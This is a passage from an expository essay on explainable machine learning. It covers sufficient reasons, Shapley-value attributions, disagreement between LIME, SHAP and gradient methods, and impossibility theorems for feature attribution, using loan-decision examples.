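The main argument for computing sufficient reasons from the model itself is that they are guaranteed to hold without exception. Methods that sample altered inputs can miss exceptions, and Marques-Silva mentions an explanation of a refused loan application that was equally consistent with an approved one. Exact sufficient reasons for opposite decisions cannot both apply to the same input, since that input would have to receive both decisions.

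Exact reasons can also expose faults in models that people regard as transparent. Marques-Silva examines a decision tree from the medical literature for diagnosing a form of meningitis without invasive tests. One of its sufficient reasons for a positive diagnosis is that the patient is over five years old and lives in a rural area. The tree would diagnose meningitis in such a patient even if the patient had none of the symptoms it tests for. A doctor who followed one patient's path through the tree would see the answers about symptoms and might not realise that they made no difference. In another of his examples, a tree for noughts and crosses makes five tests to reach a decision, although two of the tested values are sufficient.

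### Reasons that are too long

A sufficient reason can exist and still explain almost nothing. For example, if a rule approves applicants who meet an odd number of the $n$ criteria, changing any one answer flips the decision. The only sufficient reason therefore contains all $n$ features, which just restates the whole application.

Researchers accept that the size of exact reasons is a problem. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) acknowledges that they may be too large for a human decision-maker to take in, and that computing the smallest one is impractical. Researchers usually respond by weakening the guarantee, much as Anchors does, and requiring the same decision only with probability at least $\delta$, such as 0.95. This can shorten the reasons considerably.

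But the deletion procedure can fail under the weaker criterion, because adding a feature can now lower the probability. Consider the AND rule with $\delta = 0.7$, all four kinds of applicant equally likely, and an applicant refused for inadequate income despite adequate savings. The empty set qualifies, since the rule refuses three quarters of all applicants. The set {savings} does not, because the rule refuses only half of those with adequate savings. If the procedure tries to delete income first, it has to restore income and ends with {income}, which isn't minimal because the empty set also qualifies. The empty set wouldn't help the applicant, though, since it explains her refusal only by the fact that most applicants are refused.

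### Reasons that depend on impossible inputs

The exact definition considers every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Yu and colleagues point out that this can make "why" answers longer than necessary and "why not" answers suspect. In their income example, the only sufficient reason lists education, marital status, occupation and family relationship. Marital status by itself is also a contrastive set, but changing it alone would produce a person listed as both unmarried and a husband.

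Yu and colleagues address this by extracting if-then rules from the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married", and ignoring inputs that break them. The explanation can then leave out marital status. The rules hold without exception in the data but may not hold for every future applicant, so the explanation is guaranteed only for inputs that satisfy them. Yu and colleagues therefore also report which rules an explanation relied on, so that a person can check them.

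Cooper and Amgoud show that removing impossible inputs can create new problems. Suppose that nobody has adequate income without adequate savings, and that a model uses only income. For an applicant who has neither, inadequate savings is now a sufficient reason for refusal, because everyone with inadequate savings also has inadequate income, even though the model never uses savings. Cooper and Amgoud also construct a case in which the model uses only one feature but the number of such superfluous reasons grows exponentially.

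They propose dropping any reason if another reason applies to all the same possible inputs and more. Inadequate income applies to everyone with inadequate savings, and also to people with savings but no income, so they keep only the income reason. This works well here, but it could not separate the two reasons if income and savings were adequate for exactly the same people. Constraints also make finding a reason computationally harder.

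### Reasons that are too expensive to compute

Proving that a set of features is sufficient requires ruling out every possible exception, while a single exception disproves it. If there are 30 yes/no features and a proposed reason fixes five of them, there are about 34 million inputs to rule out. For models in general, this test is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

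The time needed to find an explanation depends on the type of model. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* analyses models with yes/no features whose workings are fully visible. These include decision trees, decision lists, in which the first if-then rule that applies determines the decision, and decision sets, whose rules have no order. In the table, "fast" means that there is an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and "hard" means that no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions.

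| Model | Any sufficient reason | Smallest sufficient reason | Any or smallest contrastive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | Fast | Hard | Fast |
| One decision set or list | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Majority vote of several trees, sets or lists | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The second row may be surprising, since a list of if-then rules looks at least as readable as a tree. Much of the difficulty comes from existence, because finding a contrastive set requires knowing whether the model ever gives a different decision, and that alone can be hard. Marques-Silva proves a similar result for random forests, in which many trees vote. Given a logical formula made of $n$ clauses, we can build one tree for each clause that votes "yes" when the clause is true, then add $n - 1$ trees that always vote "no". The forest outputs "yes" only if all $n$ clauses are true, so finding an input that produces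 a "yes" means solving the formula, which is a standard hard problem.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* also shows that all of these problems become manageable for a vote of a few small trees, or of a few lists with few rules each. Making each tree small does not help if there can be many of them. Small contrastive sets are easier to find than small sufficient reasons, because one can try every small change. With 100 yes/no features, there are only 5,050 ways to change one or two of them.

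Defenders of exact methods reply that these are worst-case results. Marques-Silva notes that modern logic solvers often handle very large instances of hard problems, and that by 2022 they could explain random forests with thousands of nodes, a size he considered typical in practice. He was less optimistic about neural networks, because exact methods could then handle only a few tens of neurons. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, still described success as limited to relatively small networks, so the guarantee was least available for the models that are hardest to interpret.

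Testing sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, such as the training data, is faster, and the time it takes is proportional to the sample size, whatever the model. However, it can produce reasons that contradict each other. Suppose the sample for the AND rule contains one refused applicant with neither feature adequate and one approved applicant with both. On this sample, inadequate income is a sufficient reason for refusal and adequate savings is a sufficient reason for approval. A new applicant with adequate savings and inadequate income satisfies both.

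Amgoud and colleagues prove that no sample-based method can always provide a reason while keeping its reasons minimal on the sample and consistent across decisions. They describe methods that always provide consistent reasons but give up minimality, some of which run in polynomial time. With these methods, an applicant may receive a reason that includes features that are unnecessary given the sample.

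## Is there one correct way to divide a decision among its features?

A sufficient reason identifies features that guarantee a decision, but not how much each feature contributed. Under the OR rule, income and savings are each a sufficient reason for approving an applicant who has both, which leaves open how to divide the approval between them. Shapley values are the strongest candidate for a correct attribution because they are the only ones that satisfy four reasonable conditions. But the proof holds only for a given mathematical game, which the analyst has to choose.

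### The Shapley theorem

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved the theorem in 1953 for games in which players cooperate to earn a payoff. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out how it carries over to explanations. The players are the $d$ features, and $N$ is the set of all of them. The game is the value function $v$, where $v(S)$ stands for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

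$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The difference in square brackets is how much the output changes when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order, so the sum averages this change over all orders.

Shapley's theorem is that no other way of assigning scores satisfies all four of these axioms in every game:

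- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set receive the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference to any set receives zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's score is the same weighted sum of its scores in those two.

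The proof starts with simple games. For any nonempty set of features $T$, let $u_T$ be the game that assigns 1 to every set containing all of $T$ and 0 to every other set. By the dummy axiom, features outside $T$ score zero. By symmetry and efficiency, the features inside $T$ must share the value of 1 equally. Every game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so linearity determines all the scores. For example, suppose a game has value 1 if income, savings or both are present, and 0 otherwise. It equals $u_{\{income\}} + u_{\{savings\}} - u_{\{income,\,savings\}}$, so income's score must be $1 + 0 - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

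Someone who rejects an axiom can get different scores from the same game. The Banzhaf value, for instance, weights every set $S$ equally in the average. If any one of three features is enough for approval and an applicant has all three, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4, which matters if the scores are supposed to be shares of a total, but perhaps not if they are only used to rank the features.

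The inventors of SHAP proved a similar theorem from three axioms of their own. Sarpong and Commey point out that this theorem also takes the value function as given.

### The choice of reference

The simplest way to define a value function is to choose a reference input $x'$ and give every unknown feature its value from $x'$. Each input here is a pair with income first, where 1 means adequate and 0 means inadequate, so the applicant who has both is $(1,1)$. The table shows the OR rule's output for this applicant under two references, with 1 for approval.

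| Known features | Output, reference $(0,0)$ | Output, reference $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Savings | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With reference $(0,0)$, whichever feature comes first changes the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. With reference $(0,1)$, the output never changes, so both get 0. The model, applicant, decision and axioms are the same in both cases.

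Both answers are correct, because they compare the applicant with different people. The first explains why the lender approved her but would refuse someone with neither feature. The second compares her with someone who has only savings. The lender would approve that person too, so there is no difference in the decision to divide among the features.

The AND rule also gives each feature 1/2 with reference $(0,0)$, although its sufficient reasons differ from the OR rule's. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the applicant needed both features or only one. With reference $(0,1)$, the AND rule gives income 1 and savings 0. Sarpong and Commey use the same rule, written as $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, to illustrate what they call "disagreement without error". They show that Integrated Gradients also divides the output equally from $(0,0)$, but gives everything to the second feature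 from $(1,0)$. Integrated Gradients has uniqueness theorems too, but these theorems fix the path from the reference to the input in advance, and the reference is still a choice.

SHAP usually averages over many reference inputs, so the analyst must choose a population instead of a single reference. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the OR rule gives each feature 1/8. These scores add up to 1/4, the difference between this applicant's approval, counted as 1, and the average approval rate of 3/4. Each feature gets 1/2 if the analyst uses only refused applicants as the reference, and zero if the analyst uses only approved ones.

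### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the analyst also has to decide whether filling in the unknown ones should take account of the known ones. The marginal version ignores the known features and draws the unknown ones from the whole reference population. The conditional version draws them only from people who share the applicant's known features:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

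Here $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features and $X$ is a random member of the population. The two versions are equal if the features are independent.

Suppose instead that half of all applicants have adequate income and savings, and the other half have neither. The model looks only at income. For an applicant with both, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
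| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Savings | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal scores are 1/2 for income and zero for savings, while the conditional scores are 1/4 for each. So savings gets a nonzero conditional score even though the model never uses it. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because in the conditional game, learning that someone has savings changes the expected output.

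The marginal version avoids this problem, but only by running the model on applicants who don't exist, such as someone with savings and no income. If the lender switched to the OR rule, every real applicant would get the same decision, yet the marginal scores would change to 1/4 for each feature. The marginal scores therefore depend partly on what the model would do in cases that never arise.

The marginal version is probably better for a developer who wants to know which inputs a formula uses. The conditional version suits someone who wants to know which information helps predict the output, but it requires estimating how the unknown features depend on every possible set of known ones. Users can easily overlook this choice. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for computing Shapley values for collections of decision trees, offers a version of each, so changing one setting can change the explanation.

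The marginal and conditional versions can disagree even when no features interact inside the model. In an example from *GRANITE* (2026), a feature $x_4$ enters the model only through the term $2x_4$. The marginal version recovers that term, but the conditional version adds a curved component because $x_4$ is correlated with another feature.

### High scores for irrelevant features

Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued that the usual Shapley scores can mislead people even when a program computes them exactly. They call a feature "relevant" to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and "irrelevant" otherwise. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes/no features, which we can call A and B:

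| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is $(1,1)$. The output is 1 whenever A is 1, whatever B is, so A alone is a sufficient reason and B is irrelevant. But if all four inputs are equally likely, A's Shapley value is 0 and B's is 0.25.

A gets zero because its contributions cancel. Adding A first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it after B lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. A's scores also cancel across single references, since its score is +0.5 with reference $(0,0)$, −0.5 with $(0,1)$, and zero with the other two. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a feature does nothing or that it has large effects in opposite directions.

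A milder case occurs under the OR rule. An applicant with adequate income and inadequate savings is certain of approval because of her income. But if all four kinds of applicant are equally common, her savings receive a score of −1/8. The score is negative because someone with inadequate savings is less likely to be approved if we don't know their income.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that relevant features can score zero and that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for any number of yes/no features from four up, there is a yes/no model and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a model whose output changes continuously with its inputs, and in which an irrelevant feature still gets all the credit, so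 the problem isn't limited to models that jump between a few values. These are existence proofs, so they don't establish how often serious cases occur in practice.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the obvious reply that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, because a feature that is "of paramount importance for a prediction" can score zero while one that serves no purpose in any explanation scores highest. It also cites an early interpretation of Shapley scores in which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

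I think both sides are partly right. The example doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, because B changes the expected output when A is unknown and so isn't a dummy in this game. "No influence" can mean that a feature never changes the expected output, or that it can't affect this decision once a sufficient reason is fixed, and the theorem concerns only the first meaning. But people who see a ranking of features for a refused loan will often take it to show what determined the refusal, and the criticism succeeds against that reading.

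*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the choice of game rather than to Shapley values themselves. This suggests replacing the game with one that assigns 1 to any set of features that is sufficient for the decision and 0 to any other set. A feature then gets credit when adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient, as *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes. In the example with A and B, A gets 1 and B gets 0. In general, a feature's score under the new game is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

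The repaired scores also don't depend on which numbers stand for the classes, which helps when the classes are names such as "cat" and "dog". But they are never negative and add up to 1, so they can't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down, or by how much. If the output is a number, the analyst must also decide how large a change counts as a different output. For an applicant with both features adequate, the repaired scores are 1/2 each under both the OR and AND rules, so they don't distinguish the two rules either.

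Computing the repaired scores exactly is difficult because it involves testing sufficiency. Létoffé and colleagues describe a program called nuSHAP, which samples random orders of features. For complex models, it tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so its guarantees hold only for that sample. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to about zero on images of handwritten digits. The choice of game can therefore greatly affect the rankings in practice, but the two sets of scores are supposed to measure different things, and low overlap doesn't show which is better.

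### The disagreement problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often attribution methods disagree and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

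Nearly all of the interviewees (24) thought that the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead for differences in which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common.
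- Rank agreement counts only the common features that also have the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts only the common features whose scores have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation compares the ordering of a chosen set of features.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in that set that both explanations put in the same order.

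Two explanations can seem to agree or disagree depending on the measure used. Suppose one method ranks its top three features as income (positive), savings (positive) and age (negative), and another ranks them as savings (positive), income (positive) and age (positive). Feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is 2/3, rank agreement is 1/3 and signed rank agreement is 0.

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six methods. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression. The other four, including Integrated Gradients, use the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Gradient reports the slope itself, SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input, and Gradient×Input multiplies it by the feature's value. The data covered criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The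 models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks.

The amount of disagreement varied greatly. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, so they tended to put the features in opposite orders. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole patches of the image, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

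Random error is unlikely to explain most of this disagreement, because the researchers increased the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. Differences in how the methods define a feature's score explain at least some of it. On the tabular data, Gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Gradient gives a large score to a feature with a steep slope and a value of zero, while Gradient×Input gives it zero, and both scores are correct by their own definitions. Krishna and colleagues suggest instead that complex models make it harder for any method to find the true explanation, which assumes that there is one true explanation for all six methods to find.

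### How practitioners chose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they could pick the explanation they would rely on or answer that it depended. They picked KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time when it was an option, and Gradient×Input 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23 per cent, they said LIME and SHAP are better suited to tabular data.

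Checking whether an explanation matches intuition tests its plausibility. People using this test would tend to reject a faithful explanation of a model that had learned something odd, which is when a developer most needs one. One participant, however, noticed that an explanation highlighting age and race might be a sign of bias.

The paper also reports that 86 per cent of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or gave no way of resolving disagreements. This figure comes from only the 14 participants who had encountered the problem at work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five gave no way of resolving disagreements, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The study is good evidence that there was no standard practice in 2022, but the sample is too small to show how common each approach was.

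### Measurements from 2026

LIME and SHAP still disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared their overall rankings of features for a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but put only 20 of the 28 pairs of those eight in the same order, which isn't significantly better than chance. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. A lender who must give an applicant the main reason for a refusal would care more about the order than the overlap.

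The way an analyst represents a feature can also affect the scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after grouping the values of a continuous feature into bins, while keeping the prediction model fixed. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of inputs, but in some conditions up to 94 per cent had a large change in SHAP scores without a change of class. The changes were mainly in the size of the scores, not in which feature mattered most. Rerunning LIME changed its rankings more than grouping the values did. Anyone comparing LIME with another method should therefore first check how much LIME's rankings vary between runs.

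### Training and averaging for agreement

Changing the model can reduce disagreement. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks both to predict accurately and to make Gradient and Integrated Gradients agree. On a dataset of Californian housing, the two methods' pairwise rank agreement on unseen data rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not target, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. The training reduced accuracy modestly, by less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity, for example.

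Methods could agree because their explanations had become uninformative, so Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that couldn't help with prediction. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these among its top five features 11.8 per cent of the time for ordinary models and 9.1 per cent for models trained for agreement. This suggests that the training didn't ruin the explanations. But the test is a weak check of their correctness, because a method could ignore the random features and still misrank the real ones. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no known correct scores.

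The training also made the networks closer to linear, but that alone did not account for the agreement, since another technique that made the networks more linear barely improved it. This approach may appeal to a developer who is still choosing a model and wants the choice of explanation method to matter less. It can't help someone who has already been refused a loan, because it produces a different model instead of explaining the one used to refuse them.

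Others combine the explanations instead of changing the models. Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, tested six ways of doing this on four artificial datasets. They had written the rule behind each dataset, so they knew which three or four features mattered. Averaging each feature's rank identified the right features in only 2 of 20 tests, and the harmonic mean always failed. The researchers' own formula, which gives more weight to accurate models and confident predictions, did best.

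That success is hard to interpret as success in explaining a model. The test scores a method on how well it recovers the rule behind the data, but some of the models had learned the rule badly. One accounted for only about 40 per cent of the variation in its target. A faithful explanation of that model might well highlight the wrong features, and giving it less weight would improve the result for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

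Averaging makes most sense when the scores have the same units and meaning. By linearity, the average of Shapley values for two references is the Shapley value for a population split evenly between them. In the OR example, averaging the scores of 1/2 and 0 gives each feature 1/4, which is its Shapley value for that mixed population. The average of a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value has no such interpretation.

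### Is agreement evidence of correctness?

*XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats agreement between methods as a "practical indicator of explanation robustness". On German credit data, its methods gave similar patterns for the length and amount of the loan, among other features. Agreement is useful because the conclusion then doesn't depend on which of those methods the analyst chose. *GRANITE* uses the same idea by searching for regions of the input space where different explanations agree.

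But agreement between methods is only weak evidence that a conclusion is right, because the methods can share assumptions. In the suppressor example, several methods give importance to a feature that is unrelated to the target, and their agreement would reassure a scientist who was about to draw the wrong conclusion. Counting votes has a similar weakness, because if two of six methods compute almost the same thing, they will nearly always agree, and the second vote adds little to the first.

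Methods that disagree may each be correctly measuring something different, so disagreement is not strong evidence of error. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind a study's scores, which would at least let readers tell what each score measures.

### Explanations from an interested party

A lender, unlike the analyst considered so far, may have a reason to prefer one answer over another. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan has an incentive to give an explanation that is hard to challenge, because the applicant may use it to contest the refusal.

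The bank makes most of the choices on which an explanation depends, from the method to the reference data, so it can influence the explanation without lying or tampering with a program. It can even change the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs, which affects many explanations but few real decisions. Bordt and colleagues argue that many of these choices are plausible and that an outsider has no objective standard for rejecting them.

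The choice of reference data alone can conceal discrimination. Under the marginal version, a feature scores zero if everyone in the reference data shares the applicant's value for it. If a model directly penalises women and the bank compares each woman only with other women, her sex will score zero. The bank could defend this as comparing like with like, and its arithmetic would be correct. Exact sufficient reasons wouldn't remove the bank's discretion either, since a decision can have thousands of them and the bank could choose which to report.

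Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should test the model directly. Even to check that the explanations have anything to do with the model, she needs to submit inputs and see the decisions. With that access, she can also measure how the model treats different groups, using data she chose herself. Access to the source code and training data would let her rule out tampering, but not determine which of two properly computed explanations is correct.

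This is a strong argument against relying on a bank's explanations to detect discrimination. It is weaker as an argument that the explanations are useless, because most applicants can't query the model and may have no examiner acting for them. A regulator could also reduce the bank's discretion by fixing the method, its settings and the reference data in advance. The bank would still choose its model, and the regulator would have to decide whom applicants should be compared with, a policy choice that Shapley's theorem doesn't determine.

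## Does a feature attribution reveal how the model behaves?

An applicant can't tell from SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores alone whether a higher income would help her. Her income could have an exact score of +2, and a higher income might still not help. This would remain true even if a regulator fixed the method, its settings and the reference data so that each decision had only one list of scores.

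### Reading scores as a test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The reader starts with two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input $x$. For recourse, the hypotheses might be that raising income lowers the output and that raising income raises it. For spurious features, such as a watermark in an image, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant when the feature changes by up to some distance $\delta$, and the alternative is that the output varies significantly. A test is any rule that maps the attribution scores to a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

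The test's sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the null hypothesis is false. Its specificity is the probability that it doesn't reject the null hypothesis when it is true. Many different models satisfy each hypothesis, so each quantity is calculated for the model on which the test does worst. A perfect test has a sensitivity and specificity of 1. Ignoring the scores and rejecting at random with probability $p$ gives a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing.

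The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, so that its scores add up to the output for $x$ minus the average output on the reference data:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions $f_j$ of single features, each feature's score is the one it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME's scores need not add up in this way, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

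Suppose the model could be any piecewise linear function, meaning one made of straight segments. Neural networks with ReLU units, a standard component, can represent such functions. Then for every complete and linear method, and every test that uses only its scores,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

So no such test can guarantee better performance than a coin.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

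Four single-feature models are enough to show how the proof works. Each takes an income in euros and returns a credit score, which varies linearly between the incomes listed in the table. The applicant earns 50,000 euros, and the reference input is an income of zero.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 40,000 | At 50,000 | At 60,000 | Attribution to income | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
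| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Output rises |

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the output at 50,000 minus the output at zero. Models A, B and C therefore have the same attribution, although a raise would help the applicant under A, hurt her under B and do nothing under C. Model D is identical to A at incomes of 40,000 and above, but its attribution is zero. Income can therefore have a score of zero even when the model's output changes with income near 50,000.

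Any rule that uses only the score to decide whether a raise would help returns "yes" with some probability $p$ when the score is 2. That probability is the same for A and B because both have a score of 2. The rule's sensitivity is therefore at most $p$, because of model A, and its specificity is at most $1 - p$, because of model B.

Adding more features doesn't help the reader. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, completeness and linearity together give feature $j$ the score

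$$\phi_j(f) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

A feature's score depends on the value of $f_j$ at $x$ and its average over the reference data, but not on its slope near $x$. We can therefore give $f_j$ any slope near $x$ and adjust it further away until the average produces whatever score we want. Doing this for every feature, with opposite slopes in two models, gives them the same scores but opposite behaviour near $x$. Some of the reference data must lie outside the neighbourhood of $x$, where we make the adjustment.

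All four models in the table are generalised additive models of the simplest kind, sums of one-feature functions. SHAP works best on such models, because it recovers exactly how far each function's value lies above or below its average. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), a blog post, warns that proving SHAP right in this simple setting is far from solving explainability. The table supports a stronger warning that, even for these models, a correct contribution doesn't answer the applicant's question about a raise.

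The mismatch arises because SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the applicant with a reference that may be far away, while she is asking about incomes close to hers. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight attribution methods, including these two and LIME, all approximate the model with a simpler function. They differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. An approximation over a wide neighbourhood can be good overall and still have the wrong slope near the applicant.

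### "Can fail" and "always fails"

The headline of Kessler's popular account of the theorem, *A PNAS Paper Proved SHAP Cannot Beat a Coin Flip*, is wrong, but its summary correctly reports that the methods "can fail". The abstract of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) also claims only that complete and linear methods "can provably fail to improve on random guessing". Sensitivity and specificity are measured on the worst-case model, so a test could be right about 99 per cent of the networks people actually train and still count as no better than a coin flip.

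Knowing more about the model can remove the problem. If the applicant knows that the model is linear, she can get the exact slope by dividing her income's score by the difference between her income and the average income in the reference data. It also helps to make the weaker assumption that raising income either never lowers the output or never raises it, whatever the other features are. Then, if her income is above that of a single reference applicant and SHAP gives it a positive score, a raise can't lower her output. Model B breaks this assumption because its output rises with income at first and then falls.

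But the failures also occur with ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues write that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple one it gets wrong. Model B, for instance, has no more kinks than model A. Someone who knows only that the lender uses a neural network can't rule B out, and if she considers the two equally likely, her test will be right about them only half the time.

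Better computation wouldn't fix this, because the theorem already assumes exact scores. In a related result, *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that neither Shapley values nor LIME can reliably detect which features are important near an input, even with exact computation and independent features.

### What happened with trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how the methods perform on ordinary networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on real data. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features, and compared the scores with how each network behaved near the input. The recourse task was to test whether the output increased or decreased with a feature, and the spurious-features task was to test whether the output varied with the feature at all. The data included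 wine measurements and small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection.

The pairs of sensitivity and specificity were close to what random guessing can achieve. Accuracy was sometimes above 50 per cent, but only because one answer was more common, and a guesser who knew this could have done as well.

These results count less against using attributions for recourse than they seem to, because the test used only the sign of the score. The sign can mislead even for a linear model. Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for every 1,000 euros of income, the average income is 30,000 euros and the applicant earns 20,000. Her income's SHAP score is $2 \times (20 - 30) = -20$. It is negative because she earns less than average, even though a raise would help her. Dividing it by $-10$, the difference between her income and the average in thousands of euros, recovers the correct slope of 2. A score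 near zero is also ambiguous, because in a linear model any feature whose value is close to the average has a score near zero, however steep the slope.

Interviews by Krishna and colleagues showed that practitioners pay attention to the signs of the scores, so the experiments tested a realistic way of reading them. But the experiments tried only particular readings on trained networks, so they don't show that the best possible reading would fail on typical networks. The theorem covers every reading, but it guarantees failure only on some models.

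### When an explanation is informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* asks more broadly whether an explanation reveals anything about the model beyond what the decision reveals. The answer depends on what the recipient already knows, which the paper represents as a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models she considers possible. Learning the output $f(x_0)$ for her input $x_0$ narrows the class to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give this output. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models that also have the same explanation at $x_0$.

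An explanation is trivial if it rules out no possible models. For example, "the model refused you because its output was a refusal" is perfectly faithful but trivial. But ruling out a few models isn't enough to make an explanation useful. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the slope at $x_0$ is zero excludes only the trees with a jump exactly at $x_0$, which leaves the recipient knowing little more than before.

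The paper therefore requires an informative explanation to reduce the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. Draw $n$ inputs at random, label each $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a fair coin, and find the function in the class that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that match:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \bigl(s_1\,g(z_1) + \dots + s_n\,g(z_n)\bigr)\right],$$

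where $s_i$ is the label of the random input $z_i$. If the models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ can still fit random labels as well as those in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the explanation has placed no useful limit on what the model does elsewhere.

The table lists the main results. An anchor here is a rule describing a region around the input.

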